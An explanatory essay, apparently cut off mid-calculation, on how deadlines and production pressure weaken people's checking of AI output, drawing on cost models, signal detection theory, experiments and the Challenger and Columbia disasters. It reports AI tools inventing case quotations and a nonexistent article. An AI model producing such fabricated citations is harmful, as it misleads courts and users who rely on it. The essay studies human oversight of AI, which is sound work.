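# How urgency erodes operators' standards for AI reliability

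## What does it mean to lower a standard for AI reliability?

An operator is a person or organisation that uses an AI tool and decides, for each output, whether to act on it or check it first. Every operator has some standard of reliability, written down or not. Under pressure for results, an operator may lower that standard and accept errors it would once have refused, even though the tool is no better than before. To an observer, this looks much like justified trust in a tool that has improved. Telling the two apart takes a few definitions and some arithmetic.

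On 5 May 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Joseph Guy, a former Homeland Security official, to answer further questions under oath on the afternoon of 8 May. The next day Guy's lawyer, Jason Greaves, filed an emergency motion to stop the questioning. *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the order denying that motion, lists three quotations that do not appear in the cases Greaves had cited for them. The opposing lawyers had already pointed this out in writing, but Guy's counsel still did not know about it at the hearing on 13 May. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026), Greaves then said in a declaration that he had drafted the motion with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, because of "tight time constraints". He had sent the draft to an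 associate for fact-checking, and had himself reviewed the cases "generally" without checking the quotations. The firm already had policies on AI use.

A lawyer explaining himself to a judge has a motive to cite time pressure, so his explanation of the cause deserves some caution. The dates, however, come from the court's record.

### The rule, the threshold and the effort

Several different things can loosen in an office like that one. One is the *written standard*, the rule on paper. It may be a duty, such as verifying every citation, or a number. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, uses a tolerance of 1% for errors that remain in the output. Anyone who wants to relax a written standard has to rewrite it, which usually leaves a date and a signature.

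The *error threshold* is the highest error rate at which an operator will still act on a tool's output without checking it. It can be inferred only from what the operator does. A firm can keep a 1% tolerance in its manual for years while its staff accept unchecked output from a tool they would privately guess is wrong 5% of the time.

*Scrutiny* is the effort that actually goes into checking, whatever the rule requires. For example, a law clerk for Wingate, a US federal judge, drafted an order of July 2025 with help from the AI tool Perplexity. The judge's chambers normally put drafts through several levels of review, including cite-checking tools, but this one was docketed without them. Wingate cited no deadline when he explained this in written answers to Senator Grassley, so scrutiny can evidently lapse even without time pressure. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor,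 makes the same distinction when it calls human oversight "meaningful" only if it improves decisions and is not just a procedural formality.

By this distinction, the Greaves motion was a failure of scrutiny; the written standard had not changed. *Drift* is a gradual loosening of a threshold or of scrutiny that no evidence of better performance justifies. The motion is not evidence of drift, because Greaves said he had never before drafted a brief with an AI platform.

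Urgency is a shortage of time before a decision has to take effect. *Production pressure* is its organisational form, a demand for timely results that competes with checking and caution. Older research offers several accounts of how a standard might wear down. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, used the term *normalization of deviance* to describe how people come to accept a known departure from a standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. *Automation complacency* is too little monitoring of an automated system, usually because it has been reliable. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found it where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as they often do in a busy office. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement,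 so a biased reviewer may notice a problem and still follow the advice.

### When does a check pay?

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, L the loss if a wrong output goes through, d the share of errors that a check catches, and k the cost of the check, delay included. A check saves p × d × L on average, so it pays when

p × d × L > k

and the break-even error rate, which is the threshold of an operator who weighs costs in this way, is

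p* = k / (d × L)

Above p* the operator checks. Below it, the operator acts on the output as it stands.

W. Edwards Deming proposed nearly the same rule for factory parts in 1986. As Michel Baudin's blog (2017) explains it, inspecting every piece saves money when the share of defective pieces exceeds the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Deming's version assumes that inspection always finds the defect (d = 1), and that assumption is often the weak point when the rule is applied to AI output.

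Suppose an uncaught error costs $10,000, a check catches 80% of errors, and the reviewer's time costs $40. The threshold is 40 / (0.8 × 10,000), or 0.5%, so the operator will act on the tool's outputs without checking them if up to one in 200 is wrong. If a deadline means that the same check holds up work other people are waiting for, and this raises the cost of the check to $400, the threshold rises to 5%, or one output in 20, even though the written standard and the operator's opinion of the tool haven't changed.

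If k is $40 again but the reviewers are tired and catch only 20% of errors, the threshold is 2%. With both the deadline and the fatigue, it rises to 20%.

Fatigue can make skipping review look rational, because tired reviewers check poorly. Suppose a tool is wrong 1% of the time, and leaving its output unchecked costs the operator an expected $100 per output. Tired reviewers cost $40 and prevent only $20 of those losses, which brings the total to $120, so a manager who compares the two totals will drop the review. Rested reviewers would have brought the total to $60. The manager's comparison is correct for tired reviewers, but it treats the rate at which reviewers catch errors as fixed, when the manager could improve it.

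*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error review in the US food-aid programme SNAP, splits d into two stages. In its standard setting, the AI tool flags 80% of the errors it can detect and a human reviewer corrects 80% of those flagged, so together they remove 64% of detectable errors. Failed corrections still take up review time, so, as in the formula, they lower d but leave k unchanged.

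*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a fuller model of the same choice, in which a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI tool and how hard to check the result. Extra effort brings diminishing returns, and a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. In the basic version, workers know exactly how good the tool is and have no bias, yet those who are bad at spotting errors still stop checking because they gain too little from the effort. The switch is abrupt, and an arbitrarily small difference in checking ability can separate a worker who verifies from one who does not, so a manager who watches for a slow decline may be watching for the wrong thing.

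Scrutiny can fall even if the threshold for review stays the same. If reviewers replaced the $40 check with a $10 glance that catches 20% of errors, the threshold would be 10 / (0.2 × 10,000), which is still 0.5%. The same outputs would go to review, and the records would list them all as reviewed. But for a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, the total cost per output would rise from $80 with the full check to $170 with the glance, compared with $200 with no check.

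A deadline can also have a more direct effect than raising k. When Huang and colleagues limit their workers' time, some who would otherwise have done the task by hand no longer have time to. Since they are also weak checkers, they give it to the AI tool and pass the result on unverified. A federal attorney described something close to this in testimony that appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). He had saved another filing over the draft of a brief, "panicked" when he discovered it, used AI to catch up, and did not go back to verify the quotations. The judge found him less than candid and rejected his claim that the false citations were unintentional, so the testimony is weak evidence about his state of mind. The ruling is clear that, under the written standard, lawyers are responsible for the authorities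 they present "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief", and that losing the draft did not relieve him of that duty.

All of this assumes that the operator knows p, but operators often know only its average across tasks. One model in *The Checking Problem* scored 92.7% across all the study's workflows but 31.9% on reconciliation, which involves determining whether a statement balances and by how much it is out. An operator who set the level of review by the overall score would expect about 7 errors in 100 reconciliations and get about 68. Even the strongest systems normally perform unevenly, a pattern that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call "jagged" in *International AI Safety Report*. So p has to be the error rate for the task at hand, and an operator who stops checking no longer collects the evidence needed to estimate it.

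### When someone else bears the loss

The example has so far assumed that operators pay for their own mistakes. Suppose instead that only a tenth of the $10,000 loss falls on the operator and the rest falls on customers, patients or the other side in a lawsuit. The operator's threshold becomes 40 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 5%, the same as under the tenfold deadline, but without a deadline. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, a check costs the operator $40 and saves the operator $16 and other people $144 on average. Skipping the check makes sense for the operator, but it leaves everyone taken together $120 worse off per output.

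The same split can occur within one organisation. In Huang and colleagues' default example, success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution. The worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A worker who values the saved effort at 2.5 units gains a net 1.1 units by passing on the AI's output unread instead of doing the task. The institution, which values that effort at three-tenths as much, loses a net 1.85 units.

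In both court cases, the opposing side ended up doing the checking. Sanctions shift part of L back onto the person who could have checked with less effort. The North Carolina court reasoned similarly that excusing lawyers who do not verify would encourage irresponsible use of the tools. It settled on a public reprimand because the attorney had already suffered serious professional consequences.

### Which changes count as drift?

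An operator can be right to raise the threshold. If the delay really does cost $400, then 5% is the right threshold for as long as it costs that much. A better tool lowers p but leaves the threshold, p*, unchanged. Once p is below p*, a check costs more than it is expected to save, so the operator is justified in trusting the tool without one. The standard drifts when the deadline passes and k returns to $40 but the operator keeps the 5% threshold, or when successive deadlines make people feel that a delay costs $400 when it really costs $40. An outsider who sees only that the operator has stopped checking cannot tell which of these has happened without knowing p, k and L at more than one date.

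### Accepting more, or seeing less

There is another ambiguity in d, because two reviewers can let the same number of errors through for different reasons. One demands more proof of a fault before objecting, and the other cannot tell good output from bad. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on noisy evidence, separates the two. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) distinguishes *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell two states of the world apart, from the *criterion*, how much evidence the person requires before responding. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the framework to people who oversee AI, where the two states are a faulty output and a sound one, and the response is to report an error.

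Let H be the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer flags and F the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2, where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. (The standard symbol d′, "d-prime", is different from d above, which corresponds to H when every flagged error is corrected.) The first row below uses figures from one of Wixted's examples. Each of the other rows changes either sensitivity or the criterion and keeps the other fixed.

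| Reviewer | Faulty outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Shifted criterion: accepts more | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Lower sensitivity: sees less | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

A reviewer who lowers their standard accepts more work, so they catch fewer errors and raise hardly any false alarms. A reviewer who has become worse at spotting errors also misses them, but flags work that was fine too. The catch rate alone can't distinguish the two, since even a reviewer who tossed a coin would catch 50% of the errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that tests of AI checking score false alarms as well as errors caught, because a test that counts only errors caught rewards people for suspecting everything.

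The distinction between criterion and sensitivity matters for urgency because the remedies differ. Wixted notes that instructions, incentives and the trade-off between speed and accuracy can influence where people place the criterion, so a manager who has moved it with a deadline can in principle move it back by changing what staff are rewarded for. Telling people to be stricter does not improve their sensitivity. A reviewer who has become worse at telling good output from bad needs more time, rest, or better material to check against.

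A lenient criterion can be the right one. Under Peh and colleagues' formula for the best criterion, a reviewer should demand more evidence before intervening when the output is more likely to be sound or a false alarm would do more harm, and less when a miss would do more harm. If a tool's error rate drops from 5% to 0.5%, the odds that a given output is sound rise from 19:1 to 199:1. If the harms stay the same, a reviewer should then want about ten times as strong a case before overruling the tool. Peh and colleagues define over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people who receive advice from an AI tool, also finds that accepting advice more readily improves results when the tool is more accurate than the person, even if the person is poor at telling good advice from bad, but can do harm when the person is more accurate.

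Any of this is hard to measure in ordinary work because a good tool makes few errors. A reviewer who goes through 200 outputs from a tool with a 0.5% error rate will encounter one error on average, which is too few to estimate what share of errors the reviewer catches.

Still, we can now ask fairly precisely whether pressure for results raises k, lowers d or shifts the criterion, and by how much. We can also ask whether operators return to the old threshold when the pressure lifts, or whether each rushed decision becomes the starting point for the next. If these shifts in the threshold do accumulate, we need to know what, other than an accident, would stop them.

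## Does time pressure make people accept more AI errors?

In most experiments, people in a hurry rely more on an automated tool's advice. It is less clear whether they also accept more of its mistakes, because some studies found more reliance without a significant rise in accepted errors. Psychologists have a good account of how deadlines change decisions, which partly explains why the results differ.

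### How a deadline changes a decision

*Evidence-accumulation models* treat a decision as a running total of evidence. A reviewer deciding whether a figure in an AI-written report is right takes in one clue after another, such as a matching number in the source or a date that looks off. Each clue moves the total up towards "right" or down towards "wrong", and the reviewer answers when the total reaches an upper or a lower bound. Clues are noisy, so the total sometimes reaches the wrong bound by chance. This rarely happens when the bounds are far apart, but the decision then takes longer. Because of this *speed-accuracy trade-off*, a reviewer who moves the bounds closer together to meet a deadline decides sooner but on less evidence, and makes more mistakes despite reading each clue as well as before.

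In the simplest version, let v be the average evidence gained per second, s the noise, and a the distance from the starting point to either bound. Then

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2av/s²))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

In the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches the threshold for one of two choices. If the average rate of accumulation (v) and the noise (s) are both 1, halving the distance from the starting point to each threshold (a) from 1.5 to 0.75 cuts the average decision time by about 65% and raises the error rate from 5% to 18%.

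Advice from an AI tool can act as a head start, so that the total begins closer to the tool's answer. A head start of 0.5, for example, would be a third of the way to the bound for a person with time, but two-thirds of the way for a person in a hurry. The table shows the share of wrong decisions.

| | No advice | Tool is right | Tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With time (a = 1.5) | 5% | 2% | 13% |
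| In a hurry (a = 0.75) | 18% | 3% | 59% |

A hurried person accepts most of the tool's mistakes. But advice from a tool that is right 90% of the time still lowers that person's error rate from 18% to 9%. If the tool is right only 60% of the time, its advice raises the error rate to 25%. For a person with enough time, either tool changes the error rate by only one or two percentage points.

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found that people looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid when they were under time pressure. Their results improved when the aid was highly reliable and worsened when it was not.

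Researchers can also observe people settling for less evidence under time pressure. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. Participants saw each image only through a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it they had looked at. One group had 10 seconds per bag and the other had 5. The 5-second group ended its searches earlier, especially on bags with no weapon, and was 84% accurate, compared with 90% for the 10-second group.

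In a signal detection analysis, the hurried screeners had lower sensitivity (1.96 against 2.81) and needed more evidence before reporting a weapon. However, participants knew that running out of time counted as clearing the bag, so some of the shift in their criterion may come from timeouts.

### More reliance, but more accepted errors?

Most of these experiments use students or online volunteers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology staff, including 25 pathologists and two residents. They estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, which laboratories need to know before they run genetic tests on a sample. Each participant judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week gap, judged the same images with an AI model's estimate on the screen. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and far off on many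 of the others. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

The usual measure of how far advice moves a person is the *weight of advice*:

WoA = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. A pathologist who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% has a weight of 0.5. The measure breaks down when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a normalised version:

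R = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

With a countdown, pathologists moved slightly further from their own estimates towards the AI's. On average, they closed 0.54 of the gap between the two, compared with 0.48 without the countdown (p = 0.017). The change is small. If the AI's estimate is 20 points away from the pathologist's own, the final answer moves a little over one point further towards it.

The normalised measure also leaves out the direction of the change. A pathologist who went from 20% to 10% after seeing advice of 40% would score 0.25, even though the answer moved away from the advice. R could therefore rise if the countdown only made estimates more erratic, without increasing trust in the AI. In a regression that accounts for direction, the weight on the AI's estimate was also higher with the countdown (0.48) than without it (0.41), but Rosbach and colleagues did not report a test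 of that difference. I would not rely much on the exact size of the effect.

Participants did not follow wrong AI advice more often under time pressure. Genetic sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted the cases in which a participant first put an image on the correct side of that threshold and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The errors in those cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19, but the researchers treated this difference as descriptive only because there were few cases and the errors varied widely.

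The extra reliance also had some benefit. Working alone, participants missed the true value by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, they missed by 11.7 and 12.2 points, respectively, so they were more accurate using the AI under time pressure than working alone with no countdown.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 participants pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after 2 seconds of viewing and 14.8% after 10 seconds. This was partly because their first answers were less accurate when they had less time, so those answers differed from the system's verdict more often.

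When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict cut participants' accuracy by 44% after the shortest viewing time and 31% after the longest. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with easier faces showed the same general pattern, also without significant results.

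The clearest rise in accepted errors appears in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023). Participants did logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In an experiment with 316 people, some had countdown timers on the screen and others did not. When the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, people with timers accepted 59% of the flawed recommendations, compared with 41% for people without timers (p = 0.008).

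Even so, the average score of people using the AI fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1 under the timers, while their time per puzzle dropped from 76 seconds to 41. Second-best medicines earned half marks, so people who followed a flawed recommendation often still got partial credit. Scores fell much more among people who had no AI, from 0.66 without timers to 0.51 with them.

### Why the results differ

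One reason is how good the tool is compared with the person. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, citing earlier research, notes that people are more likely to rely on automation when it is highly reliable and the manual task is demanding. Hua and colleagues' participants were right only 65% of the time on their own, so they had a lot to gain from a system that was right 92% of the time.

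The luggage screeners, by contrast, were slightly more accurate than their aid. They scored 88% without it, while the aid was right 85% of the time. In the half of their trials where they had the aid, they scored 86%. Time pressure did not make them depend on it more, and Rieger and colleagues point out that this was sensible. They also suggest that earlier studies found an effect because their time limits were much tighter, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid.

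The timing of the pressure also matters. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a problem before giving a first answer from the time they had to revise that answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of a shorter study period depended on the task. People usually followed the AI less when they had less time to revise.

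In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, people who answered before seeing the recommendation went along with 36% of flawed recommendations without timers and 44% with them, a much smaller rise than when the recommendation came first. This fits the accumulation model if whichever answer comes first gets a head start. People who have already committed to an answer need evidence, and therefore time, to abandon it, so a tight limit on revision protects their first answer, whether it is right or wrong. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* likewise reports that an aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice followed the person's own assessment.

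### When objecting takes more work than agreeing

A deadline puts pressure on every answer a reviewer gives, but some review systems add work only to rejections by requiring the reviewer to fix the output or explain what is wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work with 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw tables from company reports and judged whether greenhouse gas figures supposedly extracted from them by an AI were correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures and planted the errors. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one.

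Those who had to supply the right figure let more errors through, but they also changed fewer figures that were already correct. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison (68% against 66%), but no different once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and time on the task. This is close to a pure shift in the criterion, because people accepted more figures, both right and wrong, but were about as good at telling them apart. Even if accuracy is unchanged, the outcome can be worse when a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary correction, as it often would in medicine or law.

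Beck and colleagues offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no consistent effect, though the sum may have been too small or the target too hard to reach. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Even with unlimited time, an untrained reviewer might not catch many more errors of the second kind.

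Outside the laboratory, people decide for themselves which outputs to check. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. The interviewees said their checking depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One would not use output directly for high-value work but accepted it readily when little was at stake, which is roughly what the break-even rate p* implies people should do. Another said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless", and accepted lower quality to get the work finished.

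Some of these lapses were deliberate. One interviewee described the problem as one of discipline, not awareness. But another said that when really busy, "I might not even realize" it was happening, and a third noticed only after the AI had cited an article that did not exist. Interviews with twelve people about their own lapses cannot show how common such lapses are, and people can hardly report the ones they never noticed.

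Dissanayake and colleagues followed the interviews with a controlled study of 36 people who supervised an AI coding agent. Participants readily spotted faults that made a visible check fail, but they often missed faults that triggered no warning, and they often felt highly confident when they missed them. People who decide how much to check based on how confident they feel may therefore skip the checks they most need.

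### Minutes and hours, not months

*Offloading Score* (2026) set the longest time limits in this group of studies, giving people either one hour or four to build a web application with AI tools, with 20 participants in each condition. Most of the other experiments applied pressure for seconds or minutes at a time. *Offloading Score* was designed to validate a measure of reliance, and it assumed that time pressure increases reliance.

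Such experiments can show that people use a tool differently under time pressure, but this is drift only if the looser habits persist after the pressure ends. Another experiment by Swaroop and colleagues comes closest to testing this. In it, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the recommendation came first, they followed 56% of flawed recommendations in the timed blocks and 51% in the untimed ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

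The small gap may be informative, because people who had been through a timed block kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. The researchers suggest that they had learned a fast way of doing the puzzles and kept to it, though practice alone could also have made them faster. Either way, the carry-over lasted minutes, among strangers solving puzzles about aliens, with no backlog, manager or history of shortcuts that had turned out fine. To find out whether standards erode, researchers would have to follow the same operators through months of deadlines and into a quiet period, and see whether their checking recovered.

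## How do organisations come to treat known faults as acceptable?

Laboratory experiments on time pressure last minutes or hours, but researchers can use NASA's files on the space shuttle Challenger to trace one standard over almost ten years. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, which rubber seals called O-rings should have kept closed. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for years that hot gas was damaging these rings.

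### From no damage to acceptable damage

Each joint had a primary ring, with a secondary ring behind it as a backup. According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the Presidential Commission's 1986 report on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas even to touch the rings. They then loosened their standard as the damage grew.

| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
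|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Kept flying; the next top-level review did not hear of it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted it, because a ring had sealed in a test with more damage than they thought possible in flight |
| January 1985 | Hot gas had got past primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | Called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
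| April 1985 | A primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed; its backup had eroded too | Imposed a formal "launch constraint", then waived it for every later flight |

Until 1984, any O-ring erosion counted as a departure from the design. The decisive change came that year, when erosion became acceptable within a limit because Thiokol had calculated that it could go no deeper than 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches removed had held in a laboratory test, which left a margin of only about 5%.

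Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes a sequence that repeated across shuttle launches. Engineers identified new damage as a sign of danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle then flew and returned, and that success became a precedent for the next decision. Engineers therefore compared each flight with the last one accepted, and no longer with the original design standard.

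Small steps of this kind add up quickly. Suppose a firm accepts output from an AI tool with a 1% error rate, and at each review tolerates a rate up to 10% higher than the last one it accepted. The accepted rate could reach 2.6% after ten reviews and 6.7% after twenty. If the firm applied the same tolerance to the original 1% every time, the accepted rate would never go above 1.1%.

Each step at NASA had some basis. For example, damage became more common partly because of a safety check. Technicians tested the seals by forcing air between the two rings, and raised the pressure so that the putty protecting the joint could not hide a leak. The higher pressure also left holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. Damage of some kind appeared in the main joints on one of the first nine flights, and on more than half of the flights after the change. Engineers at Thiokol knew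 about this side effect but thought the better test justified it.

The clearer sign of drift is how differently NASA treated good and bad news. When later tests indicated that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, cited this as a wider margin. But NASA did not change the limit when the ring from April 1985 turned out to have lost almost twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that this result should have cast doubt on the analysis of the other joints. He replied that the ring had probably never been able to seal, and that a weak leak test had missed this.

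### Who had to prove what

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. The coldest launch so far had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, when soot got past the primary rings. On the evening before the 1986 launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reproduces testimony from several of them.

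Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by their reasoning but would not launch over the company's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without such a rule. Thiokol then muted its line for about half an hour. During the break, Jerry Mason, a senior manager, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When Thiokol came back on the line, it recommended launching.

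Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected, testified that they had "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Reviews before a flight normally required Thiokol to show that it was ready. Lund similarly said that he had spent the evening looking for proof that the motor would fail, could not find any, and realised only days later that the roles had switched.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Nobody had flown the joint anywhere near 26°F, so the data could not establish whether it would hold. With such data, a launch goes ahead if its opponents must show that it is dangerous, but not if its supporters must show that it is safe. An operator likewise shifts the burden to those with doubts when it stops asking whether anyone has verified an AI tool's output and starts asking whether anyone can show that it is wrong.

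The engineers had a stronger case than they presented. To look for an effect of temperature, the participants compared only the flights with damaged rings, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If the seven damaged flights had been randomly distributed among the 24, all four of the coldest would have had damage only about once in 300 times. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the cutoff between cold and warm after seeing the data.

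### Calculated gamble or honest mistake?

Many people concluded that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to stay on schedule. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls this the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers deliberately break rules whenever they expect the gain to outweigh the penalty.

Vaughan began her research with this view but gave it up when she found that the supposed violations followed NASA's own rules. A waiver, for instance, was a signed document that recorded an exception after an extra review. The Commission was shocked to see the phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but it was on the charts for other shuttle parts too. The engineers who opposed the last launch had produced the analyses that justified the earlier ones.

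Pressure for results still matters in her account, but it acts earlier, by shaping what people regard as a serious problem. One booster manager told her he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster at sea. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said.

Some documents from the time fit her account less well. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management of a "catastrophe". Vaughan points out that this was a routine label for the effects of a failure, and that more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category as the boosters, but Boisjoly's memo also spelled out "loss of human life" and his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. There is also disputed evidence that NASA deliberately traded safety for schedule. In March 1983, less than a week before a launch, it waived its requirement for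 a working backup seal. Two officials said in interviews that NASA did this to let the flight go ahead, but the official who signed the waiver denied any connection.

When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, since he had seen the danger from inside the same culture. Even so, her account explains the years before the accident better than the calculator model does. People who believe they are breaking the rules rarely file signed records of it, and an auditor looking only for broken rules would have found very little. By Vaughan's count, all but one of Thiokol's engineers ended the call expecting more damage to the rings but no disaster.

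### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle after a similar history. Insulating foam had been breaking off the external fuel tank and hitting the orbiter since the early flights, although the design did not allow for it. The orbiters kept returning safely, and NASA came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam punctured Columbia's left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven.

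The official investigation found that the decisions about foam and about O-rings had followed the same course. This is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it seems, because she largely wrote the chapter of the investigation's report that compares the two accidents, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes. The facts still support her theory, because in both cases engineers knew of the fault, flights continued, and each safe return made the fault look less serious.

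### Four mechanisms

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) draws four mechanisms from research on such accidents and argues that all four also operate in AI companies.

*Production pressure* gradually moves the burden of proof onto those who urge caution. *False assurance from past success* is the habit of treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety, as Mulloy did when he appealed to 24 earlier flights.

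*Structural secrecy* is Vaughan's term for the way an organisation's structure keeps information from people who could act on it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Arguments over the boosters could take a full day at the lowest level of review, but were cut to two pages and ten minutes by the top level. In February 1985 Thiokol told NASA's booster managers that cold made leaks more likely. The top-level review two weeks later included only one reference to the damage, which described it as acceptable and didn't mention temperature. In the weeks before Challenger's last flight, NASA's tracking system began listing the O-ring problem as closed. When asked why Thiokol had proposed this without having fixed the joint, its engineer Brian Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it."

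*Weakened independent oversight* means that the people who should check a decision come to depend on those who make it. *The Silent Safety Program*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reports that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call on 27 January. Barkett and colleagues mainly mean regulators who grow too close to an industry, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. At NASA, the trouble was more that outside reviewers learned of a problem only if the engineers had already decided it was serious.

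### Drift without a decision

In Vaughan's account, somebody examines each new fault and decides to accept it. Standards can also slip without any such decision. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described everyday work as moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Managers cut costs to avoid the first, and staff save effort to avoid the second. Both efforts tend to move the work towards the safety boundary, which is hard to see until someone crosses it.

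Rasmussen also explained why backups can make this worse. When a system has several layers of protection, weakening one usually has no visible effect, because the others still hold. Each group can then relax its layer while counting on the rest. Thiokol did something like this when it justified damage to the primary ring partly by relying on the secondary one. NASA warned in its own classification that the secondary ring might not seal. Similarly, a person may skim an AI tool's output because a colleague will read it later, and the colleague may skim it because someone has already read it.

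Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, calls the long-term result "drift into failure". As Barkett and colleagues summarise his view, organisations under lasting competitive pressure adapt in small steps, and each step makes the next easier to justify.

### What 24 safe flights can show

How much safety had the shuttle's record really established? Let p be the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight, and assume that it stays the same and that flights are independent. The chance of 24 flights without a loss is then (1 − p)^24. To find the highest loss rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

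p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

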